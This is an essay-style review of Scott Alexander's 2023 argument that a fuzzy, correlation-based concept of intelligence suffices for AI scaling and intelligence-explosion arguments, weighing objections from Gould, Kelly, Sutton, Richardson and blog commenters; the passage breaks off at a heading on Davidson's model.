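# Scott Alexander's "We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson" and the objection that intelligence is not one thing

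## The objection that intelligence is not one thing

*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* is a 2023 essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote it in response to a short Twitter post about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and ability grows faster and faster. The poster held that arguments for such an explosion rest on Platonism about intelligence, and that they become "much weaker" when restated in terms of separate cognitive capacities. (The quoted words come from a reader's comment on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong. The reader thought "slightly weaker" was more accurate.)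 Alexander linked to the post but blurred the poster's name to avoid setting a crowd on a stranger. He answers that the arguments need only an ordinary, fuzzy concept of intelligence, backed by the record of large AI models.

Plato taught that beautiful things are imperfect copies of one Form, Beauty itself, which exists apart from them. Platonism about intelligence would be the view that intelligence is likewise a single real essence, existing apart from particular abilities such as remembering faces, doing algebra or planning a journey. Critics attribute this view to believers in superintelligence, who do not claim to hold it. The critics suspect that believers slip into it whenever they speak of a machine having "more intelligence", as if intelligence were a substance like water.

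This might matter for the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good first set out in 1965. Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. If intelligence is one quantity, each round of design yields a machine that is better at everything, including designing the next machine. If there are only separate capacities, each round yields less, because a system that improves at writing training software need not improve at persuasion, strategy or biology. Anyone who predicts an explosion then has to explain which capacities improve which others.

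### Three claims under one slogan

"Intelligence is not one thing" can express any of three claims, and they call for different answers:

- (a) Incoherence: the word "intelligence" has no coherent meaning, so nothing can have more of it or less.
- (b) No ranking: the word has a meaning, but it covers many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" gives no ranking.
- (c) No explosion: a rough ranking of minds exists, but it cannot support the prediction that ability will feed on itself.

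A person can deny that there will be an intelligence explosion and still treat intelligence as a single quantity. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten did roughly that, agreeing with most of Alexander's essay but finding that it supported only the possibility that machine intelligence will increase and gave no reason to expect an explosion "in the scary sense". Another, who had worked in drug development, recalled that techniques there kept improving while new drugs became harder and harder to find, and suspected that AI research would go the same way. This is an argument about diminishing returns, and it doesn't depend on whether intelligence is one thing.

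The no-ranking claim has more support among scholars. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place current AI research on a spectrum between two conceptions. "Intelligence Realism" treats intelligence as a single, universal capacity measurable in any system. "Intelligence Pluralism" treats it as a variety of context-dependent capacities that no universal measure can capture. A pluralist in this sense rejects a common measure of intelligence but still accepts that the word has a meaning.

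### Reification and the g factor

The debate over whether intelligence is one thing is older than modern AI, and its terms come from the study of people. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman built a theory on the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor is a statistical summary of these correlations. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any given test.

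In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successor Cyril Burt of reification, or treating an abstraction, such as a test average, as if it were a thing with causes and effects. Gould wrote that they had turned a "nebulous, socially defined concept" into an object with a place in the brain, a degree of heritability and a single number by which to rank everybody.

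Gould supported the charge with an argument from geometry. Each test is drawn as an arrow from a common point, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows equals the correlation (r) between the tests, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely they rise and fall together. In a made-up example, two verbal tests point in one direction and two mathematical tests point in another, 60 degrees away, so the correlation between a verbal and a mathematical test is 0.5. An axis midway between the two pairs, 30 degrees from every arrow, accounts for three quarters of the variation in the scores, and a second axis at right angles to it accounts for the rest. The first axis is g. But the axes can be placed elsewhere. If both are turned by 45 degrees, one lies close to the verbal tests and the other close to the mathematical tests. Each then accounts for half the variation, and there is no longer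 a general factor. In the 1930s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone rotated the axes this way for real tests. Both placements carry the same information, and Gould concluded that g cannot have "inherent reality" because it appears or disappears depending on which placement is chosen.

The argument is good but limited. Rotating the axes doesn't change the angle between the arrows, so the correlation of 0.5 is the same in both pictures, and the tendency of good readers to be good at arithmetic still needs an explanation. Gould also argued that g doesn't provide one, because the same factor would appear whether some people were born clever or some people had enough to eat, books at home and decent schools.

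The psychologist John B. Carroll, who spent his career on factor analysis (the technique that extracts g) and was one of its leading defenders, conceded much of this. Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, agreed that factors are not things and compared them to gravity, mass and force, abstractions that physicists use to describe events. He treated the claim that a factor causes anything as a hypothesis to confirm or refute by other means. He also insisted that intelligence has many dimensions, writing that it corresponds to a "veritable plethora" of abilities, some broader than others. Carroll's position shows that someone can use g without being a Platonist. It leaves Gould's other complaint, against ranking people by one number, largely unanswered, because a single number loses information about a plethora of abilities.

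Of the three claims, Gould mainly held that there is no single ranking. He also called the concept of intelligence nebulous, which leans towards calling it incoherent. But he was mainly objecting to ranking people on a single scale, and his argument did not concern machines that improve machines.

A blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, later applied the charge to machines, predicting that a commitment to g would hamper AI research. The same blogger admitted that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, and that IQ tests have predictive power, but still doubted comparisons between different kinds of minds. Dogs read human voices and postures in ways that chimpanzees cannot, and crows use tools, which dogs cannot, so the blogger thought it was not really meaningful to ask which of the three is most intelligent.

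### No ladder of minds

An essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, prompted that post. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and countered them with five "heresies". (The essay also appears on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.) The first heresy is that intelligence has more than one dimension, which makes "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept".

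Kelly attributed the idea that intelligence is one thing to the way technical people graph it, as a line with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. A machine then has only to keep moving along the line. Biologists once drew life similarly, as a ladder from fish up to humans, but they now use a branching picture in which bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as people. Kelly's test was to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel, by intelligence. Nobody has a measurement that can do this. Zoologists have many measurements of different kinds of cognition, and humans do not come first on all of them. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. Kelly expected AI to produce kinds of thinking that no animal has, just as propellers and fixed wings produced a kind of flight that no bird has.

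Even if there are many kinds of intelligence, one machine could still beat people at all of them. Kelly ruled this out by citing an engineering rule that no design can optimise every dimension, so a general-purpose mind must lose to specialised ones at their specialties. Two centuries of industry have produced machines that outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine that does everything an average person does, and does it better.

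Two more of Kelly's heresies concern the intelligence explosion. Kelly wrote that no known physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence presumably has a limit too, and that limit might be close to the human level. In 2017 he could find exponential growth in the resources going into AI, but not in its performance. He also coined "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of thinking holds back progress. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells take as long as the cells take. Inventing better minds also requires data and trial and error, so a machine cannot do it by thinking alone. Kelly therefore expected a "Cambrian explosion" of new kinds of mind rather than a nuclear explosion.

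Kelly claims both that intelligences cannot be ranked and that there will be no intelligence explosion, and these claims are hard to reconcile. He asks whether humans are already near the maximum, which assumes a scale that has one. He noticed this difficulty but set it aside in half a sentence. His point about colliders and cells is stronger, and it would hold even if every mind could be ranked exactly. The essay's closing paragraphs on The Technium are more cautious than its title. There, Kelly allows that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and he puts the chance of some kind of runaway AI above zero.

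*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, divided Kelly's first heresy into two claims. The first is that intelligence has many dimensions, which the post treated as an open question, at least for machines. The second is that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless, which the post rejected with a comparison to baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than the writer, because every one of them is better at each of these skills. The post added that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since a machine need not be humanlike or unlimited to outperform humans.

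We can compare minds by giving each a list of scores, x₁ to xₙ, one for each ability. Mind x dominates mind y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every ability i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one. This relation is a partial order, which means it can rank some pairs of minds and leave others unranked. Kelly's animal examples are evidence that some pairs have no ranking, but not that every pair lacks one.

Dominance is a demanding standard, though, because it fails if the human stays ahead on even one ability, and a longer list of abilities makes it harder to meet. A commenter on the Princeton CITP post asked where that list would come from, and whether we have "as good a grip" on the components of intelligence as on the skills of playing centre field. The post's writer expected machines to pass humans gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single date of overtaking. Kelly's engineering rule implies that machines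 would never pass humans in every dimension. This disagreement is about machines rather than the meaning of a word, and it depends on whether a mind that does many things must be mediocre at each of them. Alexander's essay addressed that question using the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods which exploit more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain.

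### Familiar and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) state the no-ranking claim more carefully than Kelly did. They oppose what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that one scale can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly. The sequence of narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence presupposes such a scale, and talk of an intelligence explosion often does too. Only a quantity can grow exponentially, so if minds have no linear order, intelligence cannot grow that way.

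They think the word "intelligence" is meaningful, and define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. An overall score is hard to justify, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weigh them against one another. A system might score 3.56 for overall intelligence under Model X and very differently under an equally plausible Model Y. Using humans as the standard does not help much, because the standard shifts (mastery of chess counted as a high point of intellect until machines achieved it) and because the choice of species is hard to justify. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody considers humans less intelligent for being unable to sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

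The choice of weights can determine who ranks higher. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of two abilities, while a machine scores 9 on the first and 2 on the second. With equal weights, the machine's average is higher, 5.5 to 5. If the second ability counts three times as much as the first, the person's is higher, 5 to 3.75. But if the machine's weaker score rises from 2 to 6, it wins under any positive weights, because it is better at both abilities. Arbitrary weights are therefore a problem only when being better at one ability doesn't go with being better at the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this condition, writing that a single scale throws away a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak".

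Their case about humans relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that different intellectual skills correlate poorly. This is the least convincing part of their argument, since the positive correlations that Spearman and Carroll studied are evidence against it. But the argument about machines doesn't depend on Gardner, because correlations within one species, whose members have similar brains, are weak evidence about systems built quite differently.

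The paper's central distinction is therefore between familiar intelligence, which resembles typical human intelligence in what it does or how it works, and strange intelligence, which does not. Both are matters of degree and explicitly relative to humans. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI system's is stranger than either. A strange intelligence is likely to combine superhuman capacities with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same domain. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work the paper builds on, calls present chatbots "savant" systems for this reason. She warns that people who expect humanlike AI to arrive first, as a signal that superintelligence is near, may be caught off guard.

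A bizarre mistake is therefore weaker evidence against a program's general intelligence than it seems. Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, can mislabel a picture that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that the programs are responding consistently to features that are really present in the data but that people can't see. This offers an alternative to critics' conclusion that the programs never understood their categories. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle might be enough to place a program far below us if intelligence were a single scale, but if it has many dimensions, the mistake reveals a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

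The same reasoning counts against enthusiasts. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may be a sign of wider abilities because the two tend to go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we cannot assume the same of a machine, whose score shows that it can solve the kind of puzzles on the test. They warn against generalizing from a single task or a small range of tasks. This does not rule out conclusions from a broad and varied set of tests, though they do not specify how broad it must be.

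They hold the no-ranking claim but reject the incoherence claim by offering a definition of intelligence. They commit to less about an intelligence explosion. If they are right, intelligence as a whole can't be plotted on a well-defined axis, but particular abilities, such as designing AI systems, can be plotted as well as before, and any of these might still grow explosively. They think AI is more likely to become superhuman in many respects while keeping some gaps than to surpass people in virtually all intellectual tasks. How reassuring this is depends on which abilities AI lacks. Five-finger grasping is one of their examples of a capacity that requires intelligence, but a machine could be very bad at it and still do everything that Good's loop requires.

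## Alexander's reply: fuzzy concepts, correlated abilities and the record of scaling

Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a single scale loses little information when abilities rise and fall together. Alexander had already relied on that condition in his reply, three years before their paper appeared. He first discusses how ordinary concepts work, then intelligence in people and animals, then how companies have built AI, and finally the intelligence explosion.

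### Strength as the model

Few people would call themselves Platonists about physical strength, yet everyone uses the word. When Alexander says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he is making endlessly many claims at once, including that Tyson has the better grip, that he would still have it on another day, and that a different test of grip would give the same result. One word can stand in for all these claims because most of them tend to be true or false together.

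Alexander describes two possible problems with a word like "strength". If arm strength, grip strength and winning fights were all unrelated, the word would be worthless and people should stop using it. And anyone who insisted that Tyson is objectively stronger than Schwarzenegger would be "reifying" the concept too hard, since Tyson might win at boxing and Schwarzenegger might lift more weight. He treats intelligence the same way. Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler because he does arithmetic better, learns useful mechanical principles faster, and so on. But there may be no objective answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven, because Einstein was better at physics and Beethoven was better at composing.

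Alexander concedes a good deal to the critics here. Einstein and Beethoven are as hard to rank as Kelly's octopus and parrot, and "reifying" is Gould's own charge. But Alexander denies that the hard cases make the easy ones meaningless. He also makes the concept's usefulness depend on evidence that abilities are correlated, a condition a Platonist would have no reason to accept.

Kind, Veit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is Strength?* that strength is best understood as a general ability that agents have. On their view, "strong" would describe something about Tyson himself, beyond a long list of comparisons. Alexander's argument only needs "strong" to be shorthand for those comparisons, and the comparisons to be correlated. He gives a mundane explanation for the correlation: ageing damages cells and tissues throughout the body, so healthy people in their prime have more of every kind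 of strength.

### How much a correlation of 0.72 can rank

For human intelligence, Alexander relies on the SAT, the American college admission test, whose verbal and math scores correlate at r = 0.72. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate only slightly more, at r = 0.76, and he concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is. Some causes of the SAT correlation are again ordinary. Better schooling improves ability in everything that schools teach, and *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* credits him with three more caveats: test-taking skill, access to tutoring and childhood diet. Gould had used much the same list to argue that g need not be inborn. Alexander can accept the list because his concept requires a correlation but no particular cause.

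Is 0.72 a lot? Pick two people at random and ask which of them did better on each half of the SAT. If scores follow a bell curve, the two halves give the same answer with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which for r = 0.72 is about 76 percent. With no correlation it would be 50 percent, and with a perfect correlation 100 percent. Gould's arrows show where the formula comes from. Draw the two tests as arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The difference between two random people is then a point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The tests disagree about the pair only if the point lies forwards along one arrow and backwards along the other. This happens in two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the arrows. An r of 0.72 makes that angle 44 degrees, so the wedges cover 88 degrees out of 360, or 24 percent of the circle.

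So the verbal and mathematical tests rank about three pairs of people in four the same way. The same calculation for grip strength gives 77 percent, so ranking people by left hand and by right hand would give different results for almost a quarter of pairs. Agreement is much more likely when the gap is large, as it is between Einstein and a toddler. If one person beats another by half a standard deviation on the verbal test, the chance that they also score higher in mathematics is about 64 percent; if they win by two standard deviations, it is about 93 percent. But agreement falls as more abilities are added. With a third test that correlates at 0.72 with each of the others, all three agree on only 63 percent of pairs.

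Alexander also considers a chess champion whose IQ is in the 99th percentile. One could marvel that someone who stands out only for chess scores so well on an IQ test, or that the best player in the world has a lower IQ than some professors, and conclude from the latter that intellectual abilities are poorly correlated. He thinks both are good takeaways, and some arithmetic shows that they are compatible. Under the same bell-curve assumption, someone who is z standard deviations above average at chess should be, on average, r × z standard deviations above average in IQ. Suppose the champion is five standard deviations above average, or roughly one person in 3.5 million. The 99th percentile of IQ is 2.3 standard deviations above average, or about 135. That is the expected IQ if r is a little below 0.5. If r is 0.72, the expected IQ is 154. One champion cannot settle the true correlation, but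 the example shows that two abilities can be correlated even if the best person in the world at one is only very good at the other.

Alexander then extends the comparison to other species and to machines. Humans do better on both halves of the SAT than chimps, cows or fish, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, does better on both than its predecessors GPT-3 and GPT-2. He takes it as a general principle that people, animals or machines that do better on one half also do better on the other. The animal evidence is weaker than it looks, because a chimp, a cow and a fish would all fail both halves completely, so the SAT separates humans from the rest without ranking the rest. Ranking chimps above cows requires tests that animals can attempt, and Kelly found no single order on those tests. The machine comparison is better evidence, because all three GPT models can take the exam.

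### The blob

Alexander explains why scores should rise together in machines, which have no childhood diet or schools, with a deliberately crude picture of a mind as a blob. The bigger the blob, the cleverer its arrangement and the more training data it gets, the better it is likely to perform on a very wide variety of cognitive tasks. He uses this to explain why chimps are smarter than cows, why Einstein was smarter than an ordinary person and why GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-2. Size, arrangement and data improve many cognitive abilities at once, just as health and youth strengthen many muscles at once, and this explanation doesn't require an essence of intelligence.

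His main evidence is the history of AI companies. He writes that while many others chased revolutionary new paradigms, OpenAI tried the "giant blob of intelligence" strategy, and it worked. In *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* (2024), he puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $40,000, GPT-3 at about $4 million and GPT-4 at about $100 million, a 2,500-fold increase in two generations.

Chess is a small example of an ability that improved along with the others. In early 2023 Alexander recalled attempts to make GPT-2 play. It could not reliably produce legal moves, though the legal ones seemed better than random. He then passed on a report from Zack Witten, who had played against Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a late GPT-3 or an early GPT-4. Witten found that it followed the rules and played at a rating of about 1100, the level of a decent beginner. This is only an anecdote, and other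 readers had worse games and saw more illegal moves, but the blob picture predicts this kind of improvement in a system built to produce text.

Alexander had been less confident a year earlier. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he answered the psychologist Gary Marcus, who expected language models to stop improving somewhere short of human level. Alexander pointed out that about five million years separate chimps from humans. That is long enough for brains to get bigger but probably too short for a fundamentally new kind of brain to evolve, which suggests that scaling (making the same kind of system bigger) produced human abilities. He put his confidence in this at "close to 50-50" and acknowledged that the human prefrontal cortex might have some special trick. But he rejected Marcus's certainty. He wrote that nothing in the GPT models had disproved the scaling hypothesis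 and that much of what they did supported it.

### Sutton's lesson

The title of Alexander's 2023 essay credits this view to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short piece in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a lesson from 70 years of AI research. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan their projects as if the supply were fixed, so they try to improve programs by building in what people know about the subject. This is satisfying and helps at first, but later it stops helping, and a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes it.

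Sutton gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The methods that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. They replied that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people play.
- **Go.** The same thing happened 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search. The programs that succeeded combined search with learning, playing against themselves until they could estimate how good a position was.
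- **Speech recognition.** In a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods called hidden Markov models, which did far more computation, beat them. Deep learning later went further in the same direction, with less human knowledge and huge training sets.
- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges, for simple solid shapes, or for image features that researchers had designed by hand. Modern neural networks keep little of this beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture, and they perform much better.

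His second moral is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. They should build in only the methods that can discover such things.

This only partly supports Alexander, because Sutton's claim is about which methods win, and a general method need not produce a general mind. In each of Sutton's four cases, the winning system did one kind of thing. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess, is a textbook example of the bitter lesson, but as Alexander had noted in 2022, it could not even play checkers. Taken alone, the four cases fit Kelly's view quite well, because they include a superhuman chess player and a superhuman Go player but give no reason to rank them on one scale.

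MuZero, a later program that Google DeepMind used to master several games, shows even more clearly that a general method can produce specialized systems. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel cited his friend Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was a general framework for training specialists, and that nobody could use it to train one player for both chess and Go. Sutton replied that DeepMind had not been trying to build a single agent for all the games, and that the underlying idea was completely general. He may be right about the idea, but the trained systems were still specialists.

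Sutton's remark about complexity also counts against treating intelligence as a single quantity, since one number will poorly describe a mind whose contents are endlessly complex. Alexander can fairly reply that his three ingredients describe how a mind is made, and that a simple process can have a complicated result. Sutton explains why size and data should matter more than hand-built knowledge, but Alexander has to rely on the GPT models for the further claim that one system gets better at many things at once. Sutton's cases include no language models. Alexander's "cleverer arrangement" fits Sutton's lesson only if it means designing a system that learns better, rather than building in what people already know.

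### Sutton on language models

By 2025 Sutton doubted that language models were good examples of his lesson. He had just received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying things and receiving rewards. When Patel asked him about people who cite the 2019 essay to justify scaling up language models, he called it "an interesting question" whether the models fit. They plainly use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written, and in his history the approach that relies on human knowledge loses. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another case of that approach losing.

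Sutton's deeper complaint was that language models have no goals. He likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argued that predicting the next word doesn't change the world, and that in ordinary use a model gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. Patel objected that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and surely had the goal of solving those problems. Sutton granted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to pure computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learnt. Patel also asked why one couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton answered that one could always start from human knowledge, but that in practice it had always turned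 out badly.

Suppose Sutton is right about this. Alexander would then have backed the wrong blob, but a different general learner would replace it, and the case for general systems would survive. On the old quarrel between general methods and systems that people fill with knowledge, Sutton was as firm as ever: the general ones, which researchers used to call "weak", have "totally won". (He was relaxed about the future of the lesson, which he called an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.)

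Sutton's view of generalisation is more awkward for Alexander. He sees no good automatic method for making what a system learns in one situation carry over to another. When language models do seem to generalise, he said, either researchers have fiddled with them until they did, or the problems had only one solution. He added that nobody really knows what the models were trained on. On this account, GPT-4 might beat GPT-2 at both halves of the SAT because it was trained on far more of both kinds of material, much as a better school raises a pupil's marks in every subject. The correlation would still be real and Alexander's concept would still be useful. But an AI that far exceeds people has to do things for which there are no human examples to train on, and whether learning carries over matters a great deal for those.

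### From the blob to the explosion

Alexander concludes by predicting that a very big blob, arranged very cleverly and given a great deal of training data, will be smarter than humans in many different ways. He expects it to be smarter in enough ways that the comparison to humans and chimps will feel appropriate, though not in every way, since humans aren't smarter than chimps in every way either.

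This gives up dominance, the standard that requires a mind to be at least as good at everything. It also brings back the problem of how to weight abilities, because "enough" depends on which ones count. The chimp comparison makes that problem less pressing but doesn't solve it. People agree that humans outclass chimps without having specified any weights, so weights aren't needed when the scores are lopsided enough.

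It also answers the worry that separate capacities would prevent an intelligence explosion. If abilities rise together because improvements in size, arrangement and data raise them all, a system that is better at a wide range of tasks will probably also be better at AI research and can help build a successor with the same broad advantage, even if intelligence has no single essence.

Thinking can improve some of the three ingredients more directly than others, though. A brilliant AI researcher, human or artificial, can work out a cleverer arrangement directly. But a bigger blob requires chips and electricity, and new data may require experiments, which is where Kelly's point about colliders and living cells applies. So this step makes the idea of an explosion coherent but doesn't establish how fast it would go, as Alexander accepted in the comments.

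### Unintelligent parts

A year later, Alexander sounded less sure of the concept of intelligence. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Alexander, 2024) begins with Sakana, a supposed AI scientist that proposes changes to a computer program, tests them and writes up the results as papers. Experts found the papers trivial and poorly reasoned. Alexander then discusses moving goalposts, where people name some task as proof of intelligence but stop counting it once a machine can do it. One explanation he considers is that intelligence might be a meaningless concept. Looking back over this history, he suspects that "we've deconstructed intelligence into unintelligent parts".

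This easily fits what he wrote in 2023 if the parts are the mechanisms inside a mind. Mike Tyson is strong even though no single protein in his arm is. A Platonist who expected to find the essence of intelligence among those mechanisms would be disappointed, but Alexander had said that he needed only correlated performance. By that test, calling the concept meaningless would be an overstatement, because performance can still be correlated when no single mechanism is intelligent.

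The parts could also be abilities that people once thought inseparable. In the 2022 essay Alexander recalled that Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue could beat grandmasters but could do neither. If deconstructing intelligence means separating such abilities, the remark does count against the 2023 essay, because abilities that can occur separately are less correlated. The essay's argument depends on GPT-4's pattern, in which verbal and mathematical scores rose together, being more common than Deep Blue's.

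## Whether the reply holds for AI systems and for an intelligence explosion

Most of Alexander's figures describe people, so readers asked whether abilities that go together in people also go together in machines. They also asked whether a usable concept of intelligence is a reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

### The football quotient

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Keenan Richardson applies the objection to machines in *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*. He opens with three questions, of which only the first has an obvious answer: whether Einstein or a baby is stronger, whether GPT-4 or a trained monkey is better at football, and whether language models or self-driving cars are smarter.

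Richardson illustrates what a score like IQ can do with an invented "football quotient", or FQ, which is the sum of a person's results on tests of dribbling, shooting and everything else that matters in football. FQ may underrate goalkeepers and untrained athletes, and two players with quite different skills can have the same score. But it is still a good guide to how well people play, and it would probably rank basketball players decently too. Richardson thinks IQ is like that, so he and Alexander hardly disagree about human intelligence.

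They disagree about machines. Both halves of the SAT have questions and answers in words, so a language model that does well on one could be expected to do well on the other. Richardson therefore imagines an FQ test with a written part and a physical part. Among American adults, he would expect a moderate correlation between the two, because people who play tend to learn the rules. GPT-4 might reach the 99th percentile on the written part but score zero on the physical part, because it cannot play. A trained monkey would fail the written part but might do passably on the physical one.

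Having no body was only one of GPT-4's problems. It had no long-term memory in 2023, so it might pass the bar exam but could not represent a client from one meeting to the next. Voyager, a system that played the video game Minecraft by writing code, learnt to mine diamonds but could not build a house, because it had so little vision. Richardson added that a language model need not have motor control, the use of tools or any notion of pursuing a goal. (Developers have since closed several of these gaps.)

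He thinks g exists in people largely because they share one architecture. Nearly everyone has working vision, memory, language and basic motor control, and can pursue simple goals. An AI system can have any of these without the rest. Richardson accepts that "intelligence" is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, but he thinks it is a bad question whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

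This conflates being able to take every test with doing similarly well on them. A shared architecture explains why nearly everyone can take every test, but not why people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, because something that is the same in everyone can't account for differences between them. Those correlations require a cause that varies from person to person and affects many abilities at once, as schooling and health do. Richardson is right that a machine may be unable to take a test, which rarely happens with people. It remains open whether machines that can take two different tests do similarly well on both.

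The main comment under *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* proposes a cause that could improve many abilities at once. The reader agreed that AI systems have no g factor, but with one "huge caveat", the raw amount of computation. On this account, a brain uses basically the same design of neuron throughout, but the design varies between people, so someone with better neurons is better at many things. That would fit the correlation of g with reaction speed and even with accuracy in shooting. In AI, the same part may be played by computation and by the efficiency of software such as PyTorch, which researchers use to build and train neural networks. More computation or more efficient software helps with training almost anything.

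The reader who thought that treating intelligence as a vector, or list of separate capacities, left the explosion argument only "slightly weaker" also thought Richardson's view had been sensible five years earlier, before large general models. The reader found Voyager's record impressive for a system with so little vision, and expected that such models, if given vision, could write the code for football-playing robots and earn a respectable FQ.

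The neuron theory is a conjecture, but the point about computation doesn't depend on it. How strongly abilities correlate depends on which systems one compares. The correlations would be weak or negative across a chess program, a self-driving car and a language model, since each scores nothing where the others do well, but close to perfect across successive GPT models. An intelligence explosion depends on how a system compares with the successor it helps to build, so the GPT models are the more relevant sample, and a self-driving car's inability to write is a weak objection. Three successive models are still weak evidence of a common cause, though, because any two abilities that improve over time will correlate, even if separate teams worked on them independently.

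Alexander answered a similar objection in the comments on his essay by pointing to the history of AI. Developers used to build separate programs for translation, coding, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Language models now do all of these, though nobody taught them each task separately. A commenter replied that specialised programs could still beat language models at their specialties and that the models were no substitute for a search engine. That may be so, but Alexander's argument needs one system to improve at many tasks, and a system can do that even if a specialised program is better at each one.

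### Growth without an explosion

Suppose that abilities in machines do rise together. One reply to the commenter who still saw no explosion was that growth is exponential whenever its rate is proportional to the current level, so AI would grow exponentially if the speed of AI research were proportional to the intelligence doing it. With I for intelligence, t for time and k for a constant, this is

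dI/dt = kI.

A great deal depends on that "if". The former drug developer's worry was that research gets harder as it succeeds. To include this, let the difficulty of research rise as I to the power β, and divide by it:

dI/dt = kI^(1−β).

When β is 0, progress gets no harder and intelligence grows exponentially. When β is one half, growth is quadratic, which one commenter thought could still be "quite deadly". When β is 1, difficulty rises as fast as intelligence, so intelligence grows by the same amount every year. Above 1, progress slows, as it did in the drug industry. A coherent concept of intelligence lets us write the equation but doesn't determine β.

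Other commenters pointed out that most curves that look exponential turn out to be S-curves, which flatten. The usual answer was that it would be a strange coincidence if this one flattened just above human level, because the width of the birth canal and the supply of food were probably what limited the human brain. A sceptic replied that children's brains keep growing after birth, and that elephants and whales have heavier brains than humans without being superintelligent. The sceptic suspected that the returns to brain size diminish steeply, or that bigger brains become less stable.

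Even if the quality of thought had a ceiling, a mind could still get faster. One commenter calculated that a mind running 100 times faster could learn in a day what takes a person three months. Another remarked that Excel adds far faster than any person without being any smarter at addition. That is true of addition, but speed helps in research because most ideas fail and a faster mind can get through more of them.

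Another difficulty is training data. People have written down a vast amount of human-level thinking, but a machine may have to find or produce its own material to go beyond that level, which would be slow. The Go programs in Sutton's history are a counterexample, because they improved by playing against themselves. But they could determine who won from the rules of Go. Kelly's point about experiments still applies to questions that can't be settled this way, such as whether a drug works.

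The most awkward objection for Alexander came from a commenter who applied the bitter lesson to the intelligence explosion. If progress came from bigger datasets and more computation, the commenter wrote, then cleverness in designing AI systems mattered rather little, and there was no reason to expect an AI to help much in obtaining more data or computation. This matters because an explosion requires intelligence to be an important input to AI research as well as its output.

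Alexander agreed that he was offering a "possibility proof" rather than a "truth proof". He wrote that the closest thing he had to a truth proof was an earlier post of his about a forecasting model, and that readers would have to fill in some of the gaps.

### Davidson's model

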